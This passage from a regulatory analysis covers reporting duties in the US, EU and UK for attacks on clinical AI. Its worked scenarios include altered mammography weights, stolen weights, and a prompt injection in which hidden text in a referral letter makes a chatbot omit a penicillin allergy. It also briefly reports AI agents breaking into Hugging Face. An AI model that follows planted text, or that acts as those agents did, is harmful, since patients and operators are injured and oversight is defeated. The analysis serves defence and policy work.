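The exemption encourages manufacturers to act quickly, but it covers only the correction report. If the vulnerability has already led to a reportable malfunction, the manufacturer must still send the FDA a device report within 30 days. The exemption is also only a statement of how the FDA enforces the regulation, which hasn't changed.

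### Section 524B and the 2026 guidance

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act legally binds manufacturers that have sought authorisation since 29 March 2023 for a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. They must give the FDA a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, including a way for outsiders to disclose them. They must also provide security updates, and must do so as soon as possible when a critical vulnerability could cause uncontrolled risk.

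The statute doesn't set a deadline for telling the FDA about an attack, so manufacturers have to follow the deadlines in the device-reporting rules. The statute also doesn't cover many older products until their makers change them enough to need a new submission.

The FDA's February 2026 guidance on device cybersecurity recommends ways to meet the statute, covering subjects such as threat modelling, security testing and the documents that reviewers expect to see. A manufacturer may use another method if it satisfies the law. Someone judging an incident can fairly use the guidance as a measure of good practice, but failing to follow a recommendation is not in itself a legal violation.

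### Tools that are not devices

None of these FDA duties apply to software that isn't a medical device. A note assistant that meets the four conditions in the agency's 2026 guidance on decision-support software may not be a device, even if physicians use it every day.

The same guidance describes some software that is legally a device but for which the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. One example is software that gives a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate. In practice, the makers of such software may not send reports either.

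An attack doesn't normally change a tool's legal status, because that depends on what the software is intended to do. If planted text makes a note assistant issue confident diagnoses, the assistant doesn't become a medical device. The hospital can still send the FDA a voluntary report, and should tell the supplier. Some states also require hospitals to report serious medical errors whatever caused them, so if a patient is injured, the hospital may have to report the event to a state regulator.

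Certification of health-record software is unlikely to fill the gap. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, removes and revises certification criteria to reduce the burden on developers.

### HIPAA and attacks that take no data

Under HIPAA's breach rule, a breach is an unpermitted acquisition, access, use or disclosure of protected health information that compromises its security or privacy. The hospital must presume a breach unless it can show a low probability that the data were compromised. To judge that probability, it considers what the data were, who used or received them, whether that person actually viewed or acquired them, and how far it has reduced the risk. The hospital does not have to give notice if the data were properly encrypted and the key is safe.

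An attacker who overwrites a weights file, raises a decision threshold or discards alerts without touching a patient's record may therefore cause no breach. If the attacker edits scans, the hospital will usually have to presume a breach, because the attacker had access to patient data. The resulting letter to patients might say that an outsider saw their mammograms but omit the more urgent fact that some had been altered.

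HIPAA's security rule suits these attacks better because its definition of a security incident includes unauthorised modification of information and interference with a system's operation. Hospitals must respond to security incidents and document them, and contractors that handle patient data for a hospital must report their own incidents to the hospital. A company that hosts the mammography model would normally be such a contractor. But the rule sets no fixed deadline for the contractor's report, and it doesn't require the hospital to pass the report on to patients or the government unless there is also a breach.

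The US Department of Health and Human Services issued new HIPAA rules in November 2026. According to Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, they cover data sharing and patients' access to their records. A hospital therefore shouldn't confuse the new 15-day deadline for access requests with the deadline for breach notices.

### The federal rule still at the White House

CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, could eventually cover integrity attacks much better. Organisations it covers will have to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 legal deadline for finishing it. The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form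 While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. These include the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals, but not private or university hospitals. Other organisations can report voluntarily, and a federal programme can protect what they submit from disclosure.

The 2024 proposal would have covered hospitals with at least 100 beds, small rural hospitals designated as critical access hospitals, and makers of moderate- and high-risk devices. Its definition of a substantial incident included a substantial loss of an information system's integrity, even if no one was injured and no data leaked. Altered weights on a hospital's mammography server could have met that definition, though it is debatable whether one changed file is a "substantial" loss.

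Nobody outside the government knows how much of this will survive. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, by the law firm Wiley Rein (October 2026), notes that the draft final text is not public and that the White House has often cleared such drafts within a few weeks. CISA held meetings in June to gather more views. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) interpret those meetings as a sign of possible changes. An incident team should check the rule's status on the day of an incident and shouldn't build its plan on the 2024 definitions.

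### California, New York and the largest models

California's SB 53 requires developers to report unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". AGORA, a public collection of AI laws, provides the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, as amended by New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), applies the same test to model weights. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

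Neither state requires a "bodily injury" to be severe, so in that respect the threshold is lower than the FDA's "serious injury". But the injury must have happened, whereas the FDA's malfunction rule also covers injuries that are only likely. This requirement suits clinical harm poorly because, if an altered model hides a tumour, it may take years to learn that the patient was worse off, and longer to show that the alteration was responsible.

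The 24-hour duty applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Read literally, the definition of a critical safety incident includes a theft of weights only after someone has died or been hurt, so the duty doesn't cover a theft that puts its first victim in imminent danger.

Both laws also cover harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and certain deception by a model against its developer. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon. An attack on a hospital's diagnostic software would rarely fit.

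A small medical model is outside these laws even if its alteration kills someone. The laws apply to foundation models, which a developer trains on broad data for many different tasks, and only to those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose that training a mammography model takes 10¹² operations each time it processes an image, and that the developer goes through a million images 100 times:

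- 10¹² × 1,000,000 × 100 = 10²⁰ operations

That is a millionth of the threshold. A language model with 8 billion weights is closer but still far below it. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so 15 trillion tokens would require:

- 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations, or 0.7% of the threshold

A clinical assistant built on a frontier model may itself qualify as a frontier model, because the computing power counted towards the threshold includes the original training as well as later fine-tuning. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power. A company that spends a week fine-tuning someone else's model doesn't meet this definition, so the duty to report stays with the original developer, who may never learn of an attack on the company's copy.

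SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller foundation models but doesn't require it. Both states also let members of the public report critical safety incidents. A hospital that suspected such an incident could report it this way, but the offices are required to review only developers' reports.

Illinois has passed a similar law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those in the other two. It is therefore unlikely to cover small medical models.

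### Three incidents under these rules

| Duty | Altered weights, no known injury | Stolen weights only | Prompt injection in a general assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's device report | Not required | Not required | Not required, even after an injury |
| Manufacturer's device report | Probably required, as a malfunction | Not required while the device works normally | None, because there is no device |
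| Manufacturer's correction report | Required if it repairs the device, unless an exemption applies | Possible, if it changes the device to reduce a risk to health | None |
| HIPAA breach notice | Only if the intruder also reached patient data | The same, with some doubt about data held in the weights | Only if patient data went where they shouldn't |
| CIRCIA report | Not yet in force | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |
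| SB 53 or RAISE report | No | No | Probably not |

Suppose an intruder alters the weights of the authorised mammography model at one hospital, and the hospital tells the manufacturer on Monday 1 March 2027. The hospital does not have to file a device report yet. The manufacturer should treat the event as a malfunction, because a repeat could clearly lead to a missed cancer and serious injury. Its report is due by 31 March. If it finds that other hospitals may have received the same file and need urgent repairs, it must report within five work days of realising this. If it starts replacing files on 3 March, its correction report is due by 17 March, unless it has already given the FDA the information or qualifies for the exemption.

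A duty to report can arise as the hospital rechecks patients. If the radiologists re-read a mammogram on 10 March and find a cancer that has spread since the AI failed to mark it, the hospital has reason to suspect a serious injury and has until 24 March to report it to the manufacturer. It shouldn't wait for proof that the missing mark caused the delay, because the test is whether the device "may have" contributed to the injury.

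If a thief only copied the model's weights, the device has not malfunctioned. The manufacturer may still have to report a correction if it changes the product to make a follow-up attack harder. HIPAA applies if the thief also took patient records. It is unclear whether weights count as patient data when they retain traces of the patient data they were trained on, so a hospital should at least document its reasoning.

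Even if a thief copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would not have to report it as theft of weights under SB 53 or RAISE until somebody was hurt. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

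**Prompt injection.** Suppose a physician pastes a referral letter into a general chatbot, hidden text in the letter makes the chatbot leave out a penicillin allergy, and the patient has a severe reaction. This is the only one of the three cases with a confirmed injury, but it triggers the fewest duties. The chatbot isn't a device, and nobody accessed its weights. Neither state defines "loss of control", so a lawyer could argue that the developer lost control of its model, but the legislators probably didn't have in mind a model that follows a misleading sentence.

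Under HIPAA, pasting an identifiable letter into the chatbot was probably an unpermitted disclosure if the hospital has no suitable contract with the chatbot's supplier. The hospital might then have to notify the patient of the disclosure, although it would have no federal duty to report the missing allergy to anyone. If the same language model were part of an authorised device, the device's manufacturer would have to report the injury.

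### Whether the duties should be wider

The best argument for wider reporting duties is that many hospitals use the same product. Suppose an attacker has altered it at ten hospitals, and each has a 10% chance of noticing in a given month. There is a 65% chance that at least one notices that month (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but the others benefit only if a hospital that notices tells somebody. Mascellino quotes CISA's Chris Butera as saying that "one organization's detection is another's protection". Waiting for an injury before reporting is an especially poor rule for diagnostic software, because most injuries look like ordinary disease.

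*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, makes a related argument about the largest models. It says that California will need to ensure that developers report enough information about serious incidents to the government. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers it a mistake that the law does not cover the Hugging Face attack.

There are good arguments for limiting what hospitals must report. A hospital under attack already has several deadlines, and the people who write the reports are often the ones who should be checking patients. Many comments on the CIRCIA proposal called for a narrower scope, less burden and closer alignment with other federal rules. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will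 harmonize incident reporting*, 2026), but that is hard to judge before the text is published. Early reports are also often wrong, and a duty to report every suspicion could discourage hospitals from looking for tampering.

These objections are stronger against a broad reporting duty than a narrow one. Under a narrow duty, a hospital could have to tell the manufacturer within 72 hours of confirming an unauthorised change to a clinical AI system's weights, settings or inputs. The manufacturer could then have to tell the FDA, whether or not anyone was hurt. Neither would have to report blocked attempts or unexploited flaws. The reports would need protection from early publication, as California and New York already give to developers' reports, so that other attackers can't learn from them what works.

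This would still leave out the general assistant, because it has no device manufacturer. States could drop the injury condition for altered or stolen frontier weights, but that wouldn't cover prompt injection either. The change would also do little if Congress overrode the state laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft that would block state rules on AI-model development for three years, but nobody has formally introduced it.

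## Reporting an incident in the European Union and the United Kingdom

If the mammography programme were in the European Union, the manufacturer of the altered model would have at most 15 days to report it, half the American limit. The hospital would probably have to warn a national cybersecurity team within 24 hours. Both duties can arise before anyone has confirmed an injury. Reporting in Europe is difficult because several laws overlap and took effect at different times. Article 73 of the AI Act, which people may think of first for an AI incident, has no practical effect on medical devices yet.

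The table lists the main duties as of early December 2026. NIS2 is the EU directive on the cybersecurity of essential services. A CSIRT is a national computer security incident response team, and ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Great Britain has its own device rules, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's.

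| Who must report | What triggers the duty | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device manufacturer, EU | A serious incident | National device authority | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| Device manufacturer, EU | A correction to devices in use that reduces the risk of a serious incident | National device authority | Before starting, except in urgent cases |
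| Hospital, EU, under NIS2 | A significant cyber incident | CSIRT or NIS2 authority | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after that |
| Hospital, EU and UK | A personal-data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Data-protection regulator; also patients if the risk is high | 72 hours; patients without undue delay |
| Maker of a connected product other than a medical device, EU | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | CSIRT and ENISA | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report later |
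| Provider of a high-risk AI medical device, EU, in practice from August 2028 | A breach of fundamental-rights law | An authority that each country chooses | 15 days; 2 for a widespread infringement |
| Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, EU | A serious incident | AI Office | Without undue delay; 5 days for stolen weights under a voluntary code |
| Device manufacturer, Great Britain | A serious incident | MHRA, the medicines and devices regulator | 15, 10 or 2 days, as in the EU |
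| NHS trust, England | A cyber incident that significantly affects the continuity of care | Health department | 72 hours |

### What the device rules count as serious

Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, an incident includes any malfunction of a device and any deterioration in its performance. An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead" to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health, even a temporary one, or a serious public health threat.

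This definition suits tampering because, like the American one, it doesn't depend on the cause of the malfunction. "Might lead" covers the screening programme on the day after the replay, when marks were missing for 283 women but nobody had confirmed an injury. "Indirectly" covers a missed cancer, even though the software has no physical contact with the patient.

Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national regulators, supports this reading. In its guidance on reporting terms, the group accepts that software mostly causes harm through the decisions people base on it, and recognises the same kinds of indirect harm as the MHRA. Its cybersecurity guidance, first published in 2019, applies the ordinary definition of a serious incident to attacks. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer would need a good reason to ignore it.

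As in the United States, theft of the weights alone is not a device incident, and a manufacturer whose model received an altered scan can argue that its software worked as designed. That argument is weaker in the EU because the regulation's safety requirements already refer to protection against unauthorised access and interference, as Osborne Clarke's *Revised EU medtech regulations proposal sharpens software and cybersecurity rules* (2026) explains. A product that accepts forged images may therefore have failed one of those requirements.

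### The Article 87 deadlines

Article 87 of the regulation requires the manufacturer to report as soon as it has established that its device caused the incident, or that this is reasonably possible. The time limits in the table are maximums. A manufacturer that isn't sure whether an incident is reportable must still report it within those limits. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later, which is useful after an attack because a forensic investigation may take months.

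The ten-day limit applies to a death and to an "unanticipated" serious deterioration in a person's health. Manufacturers of mammography software anticipate that it will miss some cancers, so they could argue that the resulting deterioration was anticipated and that they have 15 days. But they may never have considered that someone would deliberately make it miss them. Ten days is the safer reading, and the extra five days would help little, because a manufacturer can send an incomplete report.

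Article 87 tells member states to encourage health workers and patients to report incidents, but it doesn't require hospitals to report them. Some countries, including Germany and France, oblige professional users of devices to report serious incidents to the national authority. A hospital group that works in several countries therefore needs to check each country's law.

A separate article requires the manufacturer to tell the authorities about a statistically significant rise in events that are individually too minor to report, if the rise could affect the balance of benefit and risk. A slow attack might first appear as a growing number of complaints that the software "misses obvious things".

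### Article 73 of the AI Act

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The device regulation also covers incidents that "might lead" to harm, but the AI Act's definition requires one of these outcomes to have happened.

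Article 73 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report incidents within 15 days in most cases, within 10 days for a death, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of infrastructure. If the system is a medical device or a safety component of one, the provider reports only breaches of fundamental-rights law. The device regulation already covers harm to health, so this exception avoids two reports about the same injury.

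This leaves a small and rather odd category of incidents to report under Article 73 of the AI Act. Suppose an attacker alters the mammography model so that it misses cancers mainly in women from one ethnic group. The missed cancers belong in a report under the device regulation, and the discrimination could require another under the AI Act, perhaps to a different authority. If the attacker made the model miss cancers at random, there would be no obvious breach of fundamental rights and probably no Article 73 report, although just as many women might be harmed.

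Article 73 also protects evidence. After reporting a serious incident, a provider must investigate without delay, but it can't alter the system in ways that might affect a later evaluation of the causes without first informing the authorities. The device regulation already imposes nearly the same rule on manufacturers. The rule restricts the provider's investigation and doesn't oblige a hospital to keep using a dangerous model, so the hospital can disconnect the suspect server, leave it unaltered and run a clean copy on another machine.

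The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025, but it missed that date and published a draft for consultation in September. Manufacturers should check for a final text before relying on the draft's examples.

### What applies now and what waits until 2028

Sources appear to differ on when Article 73 takes effect. The artificialintelligenceact.eu page gives 2 August 2026, and a timeline from the law firm Abreu Advogados gives the same date for when the provisions not yet in force generally start to apply. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), from the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the obligations for high-risk AI in regulated products have moved to 2 August 2028.

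Both dates are right because they refer to different parts of the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, so it does not postpone Article 73, which is in a later chapter.

| Part of the AI Act | What it does | When it applies to AI medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter III, section 1 | Decides which systems are high-risk | 2 August 2028 |
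| Chapter III, section 2 | Sets technical requirements, including Article 15 on cybersecurity | 2 August 2028 |
| Chapter III, section 3 | Sets duties for providers and deployers, including a hospital's duty to tell the provider about a serious incident | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 73 | Requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice not before 2 August 2028 |

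The last row is an inference, because the amending regulation doesn't state it directly. Article 73 binds providers of high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a medical device high-risk doesn't apply until August 2028, so until then the duty applies to nobody. The regulation also requires the Commission to build the equivalent of Article 73 into the rules for machinery by the same date, which suggests that reporting and classification were meant to start together.

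Many products will stay outside the high-risk rules even in 2028, because a device already on the market comes under them only if its design changes significantly after that date. Cuatrecasas adds that a manufacturer can keep selling new units of the same type and model without extra obligations while the design stays the same. It isn't clear whether retraining a model on new scans counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, and these may include products for public hospitals.

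Article 73 will apply earlier to a few clinical tools. The Act lists triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use in its own right, and the rules for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027. If the same company made both the triage tool and the general-purpose model behind it, it would report to the AI Office. If the tool is also a medical device, the company would report to the national authorities instead.

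### The gap left by the Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, makers of connected products have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they have 24 hours from learning of the problem to send a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller account. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, or a month after the fuller account for a severe incident. Makers report through a single online platform, which sends the report to the national CSIRT and normally to ENISA at the same time.

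Medical devices are outside the Act because they have their own regulation. As the software company ICS points out, a cyber incident involving a device can therefore go unreported if it doesn't threaten patient safety or public health.

The gap is small for altered clinical outputs, because the words "might lead" in the device regulation already cover most of them. It matters more for intrusions that happen before any output is altered. An attacker might use a flaw in the mammography product to copy its weights, or reach the server that sends out updates and leave without changing anything. Neither event is a malfunction, but other hospitals with the same product would want to know about both. The Act can still help indirectly. If the attacker got in through a flaw in a commercial firewall, the firewall's maker has to report that flaw once it knows the flaw has been exploited.

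In December 2025 the Commission proposed to close the gap with a new Article 87a in the device regulation. According to Osborne Clarke, manufacturers would have to report any actively exploited vulnerability in a device, and any severe incident affecting its security, within 30 days of becoming aware of it. The reports would go through Eudamed, the EU's device database, to the CSIRTs and ENISA. This duty would be in addition to ordinary patient-safety reporting, and some events would fall under both.

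The proposal uses the Cyber Resilience Act's definitions, under which an incident is severe if it could harm a product's ability to protect important data or functions. Altering a model's weights by breaking into the manufacturer's update server would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether altering a file at one hospital with a stolen staff password would, because the weakness might lie in the hospital's accounts rather than in the product.

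Thirty days is a long time for an attack in progress. Suppose 50 hospitals, each the size of the screening programme, run a model with the same flaw, and an attacker uses it to cut sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 at all of them:

- 18 extra unmarked cancers a year × 50 hospitals ÷ 365 ≈ 2.5 a day
- 2.5 × 30 ≈ 74 over 30 days

The maker of an internet-connected doorbell must give its first warning within a day, so it is hard to see why the maker of diagnostic software should have a month. A responsible manufacturer would warn its customers long before the legal limit, though. The Commission also wants to extend the limit for ordinary serious incidents from 15 to 30 days, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*.

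Pulse+IT reports that MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, wants patient-safety reports kept apart from the disclosure of vulnerabilities, so that companies have time to develop a patch. The argument is good, but it is weaker when attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and a confidential warning to a CSIRT doesn't make the flaw public. The Cyber Resilience Act also lets the receiving CSIRT delay sharing a report with other countries' teams in exceptional cases. The Act's 24-hour warning, with this safeguard, would suit devices better than a 30-day limit.

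Article 87a was still a proposal in early December 2026. The Commission proposed the reform on 16 December 2025 (Amand-Eeckhout, *Medical devices*, European Parliament research service, 2026). Parliament's public health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026, according to TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations. The committee kept most of the Commission's text, with some changes (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The whole Parliament was due to vote later in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Parliament and the member states then have to agree on a final text, so the 30 days could change or disappear.

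The reform might also remove Article 73 for devices before it takes effect. The European Commission (2025) proposes moving medical devices to the part of the AI Act's list of product laws where the July regulation has just put machinery. Cuatrecasas name the few articles of the AI Act that still apply directly to machinery, and Article 73 is not among them. TÜV-Verband warn that exempting devices from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The loss for incident reporting would be modest, because Article 73 requires little of device makers. Losing the directly applicable cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 would matter more, unless the device rules reproduce them.

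### What an EU hospital has to report

NIS2 requires most hospitals with at least 50 staff to report significant incidents, meaning those that have caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to other people. The directive counts a loss of integrity as an incident, so an attack can qualify as one without stopping a service or leaking data. An altered cancer-screening model that is still running could cause considerable damage to patients, so the hospital should report it.

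The warning due within 24 hours can be short. It mainly has to state whether the hospital suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether other countries could be affected. The notification due within 72 hours adds a first assessment of severity. NIS2 is a directive, so each country writes its own law to implement it, and several missed the October 2024 deadline. The hospital should have the national form and telephone number ready in advance.

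The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds reporting duties if the attack affects personal data. Its definition of a breach includes unlawful alteration as well as loss, disclosure and access. If an intruder edits a scan or deletes a penicillin allergy from a record, the hospital has a breach, even if no one copied the data. It must notify the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and it must tell patients if the risk to them is high. Deleting an allergy could kill a patient, so the hospital would have to tell the patient what had changed. The European Commission has proposed requiring notice to the regulator only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours, so hospitals should check the current limit.

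Altered weights fit the GDPR's definition of a personal data breach less well. An edited weights file is not obviously anyone's personal data, and a wrong score the model later produces is new data rather than altered data. Stolen weights may expose personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and needs to be assessed case by case. If an attacker could learn from the stolen weights which patients were in the training data, the organisation responsible for that data should assume it has a breach to assess.

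### Stolen weights and the largest models

Since August 2025, the AI Act has imposed separate duties on developers of the biggest general-purpose models. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must protect it against attack and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The threshold is a tenth of California's and New York's, but clinical models are still far below it. Training the language model with 8 billion weights took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, about 7% of the threshold.

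Theft of weights alone isn't a serious incident under the Act's definition, because nobody has died or lost any rights. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, developers who sign agree to send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights. They agree to report even if nobody has been hurt, which makes the code much more useful than the American state laws as a warning of later attacks, but signing is voluntary.

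The Act could also cover the case that American law handled worst, the severe allergic reaction after a general chatbot followed hidden text in a letter. Serious harm to health that a model causes indirectly counts as a serious incident, and the code gives the developer 15 days to make the first report. But the developer can report the reaction only if it learns of it, and no rule requires the hospital to tell the developer. If another company has adapted the model for clinical use, the original developer normally remains responsible for reporting. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company that adapted the model becomes a provider of it only if its own training used more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original.

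### The United Kingdom

Great Britain's rules for devices after sale have applied since 16 June 2025. They define a serious incident much as the EU does and set the same limits of 15, 10 and 2 days. A manufacturer has to report once a link with its device is reasonably possible, even without a complete explanation, and in cases of doubt it should report first and investigate afterwards. It therefore doesn't need to know whether a fall in performance came from an attack, a new scanner or a faulty update before reporting it, since all three are reportable if they might lead to serious harm.

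Hospital staff can report problems to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme, but the device rules don't oblige them to. NHS organisations in England also record patient-safety events in a national system. If a patient has suffered moderate or serious harm, or still could, the provider has a legal duty of candour, which means telling the patient what happened and apologising. If tampering leaves a woman's cancer unmarked, that duty may apply well before anyone has established the cause.

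The UK's cybersecurity rules are weaker than NIS2 for tampering that leaves a clinical AI system running. Under 2018 regulations, an NHS trust must report an incident within 72 hours if it significantly affects the continuity of an essential service. Ransomware that closes a radiology department meets that test, but tampering that makes a screening model miss cancers might not, because the service continues.

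The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to widen these rules. It would require a first notification within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours, and would bring in companies that manage IT systems for others. It would also cover incidents that could have a significant impact but haven't yet had one, which could include an altered model found before it causes harm. The new duties would bind hospitals only after Parliament has passed the bill and ministers have brought the relevant parts into force. An incident team should check whether both have happened before treating the new deadlines as binding. In the meantime, it should aim to notify within 24 hours, since an early warning does no harm.

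The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. If someone plants text that misleads a note assistant, the reporting duty depends mainly on whether the assistant is a medical device and whether patient data was altered or disclosed.

### Why few reports don't mean few incidents

Most of these duties depend on a clinician noticing something wrong and telling somebody. Experience with medicines suggests this rarely happens. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that typically about 94% of drug side effects went unreported. The share may be higher for errors by AI tools, because a side effect is visible to the patient, whereas an AI error can look like a doctor's oversight.

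AI scribes, which draft notes from a recorded appointment, are a good test of the system because so many clinicians use them. Suppose scribes write 500,000 notes a month, one note in 50,000 contains an error that might lead to serious harm, and staff report 6% of these errors:

- 500,000 ÷ 50,000 = 10 serious incidents a month
- 10 × 0.06 = 0.6 reports a month

The chance of a month with no reports is then about 55% (e^−0.6), so a regulator that receives no reports about AI scribes in one month has learned almost nothing. After six months without a report, it could begin to doubt the assumed rate, because the chance of that would be under 3%. But it should first check whether there was a working route for reports. NHS England warned in June 2025 that scribes which didn't meet its standards were widely used. A supplier that doesn't regard its product as a medical device is unlikely to have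 a process for reporting to the MHRA, and a doctor who installed the tool without approval has a reason not to report an incident.

Tampering makes the problem worse, because even a clinician who reports that the software missed a tumour will probably describe it as an error. The manufacturer then has to connect that report with others and consider whether an attack caused them. Reporting forms could help by asking which software version was in use and whether anyone has checked the model file against the original.

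### One altered model under both systems

Suppose an intruder alters the weights of the mammography model at one hospital. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the hospital confirms that the weights file doesn't match the signed original and immediately phones the manufacturer. The table gives the deadline for each report under the rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Latest time | Hospital and manufacturer in the EU | Hospital and manufacturer in England |
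|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | Hospital sends its NIS2 warning | No duty under the 2018 regulations |
| Wednesday 3 March | Manufacturer reports, if it already knows that the file threatens patients at many hospitals | The same, to the MHRA |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | Hospital sends its NIS2 notification, and a breach notice if the intruder reached patient data | Hospital sends a breach notice if the intruder reached patient data, and a cyber report if the attack significantly disrupts screening |
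| Tuesday 16 March | Manufacturer reports the serious incident | The same, to the MHRA |
| Sunday 4 April | Hospital sends its final NIS2 report | No duty under the 2018 regulations |

The manufacturer's report is due on 16 March, even if the replay is unfinished, because the altered model might lead to a missed cancer. If the manufacturer learns on 10 March that a woman's cancer has spread since the AI failed to mark it, it should report her case by 20 March, under the stricter ten-day limit, and tell the authority that the case is part of the same attack.

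Replacing the file at other hospitals is a corrective action, so the manufacturer should inform the authority before starting, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. The manufacturer should also keep a copy of the altered file, and it should not change the affected server until it has told the authority what it intends to do.

No report is due under Article 73 in March 2027, and the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to the device. In England the manufacturer has the same deadlines as in the EU. The hospital might have no legal duty to report the attack if screening continues and the intruder never reached patient data, but it should still submit a Yellow Card report on the first day because other hospitals may be running the same file.

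A hospital in the EU may have to report to a CSIRT, a data-protection regulator and, in some countries, the device authority in the same week. It can send them all the same dated summary if this gives the product and version, the hash of the altered file, the period of use and the number of patients with changed results. The first line should state that someone has altered a model used to diagnose patients, so that the recipient doesn't file the report with routine software faults.
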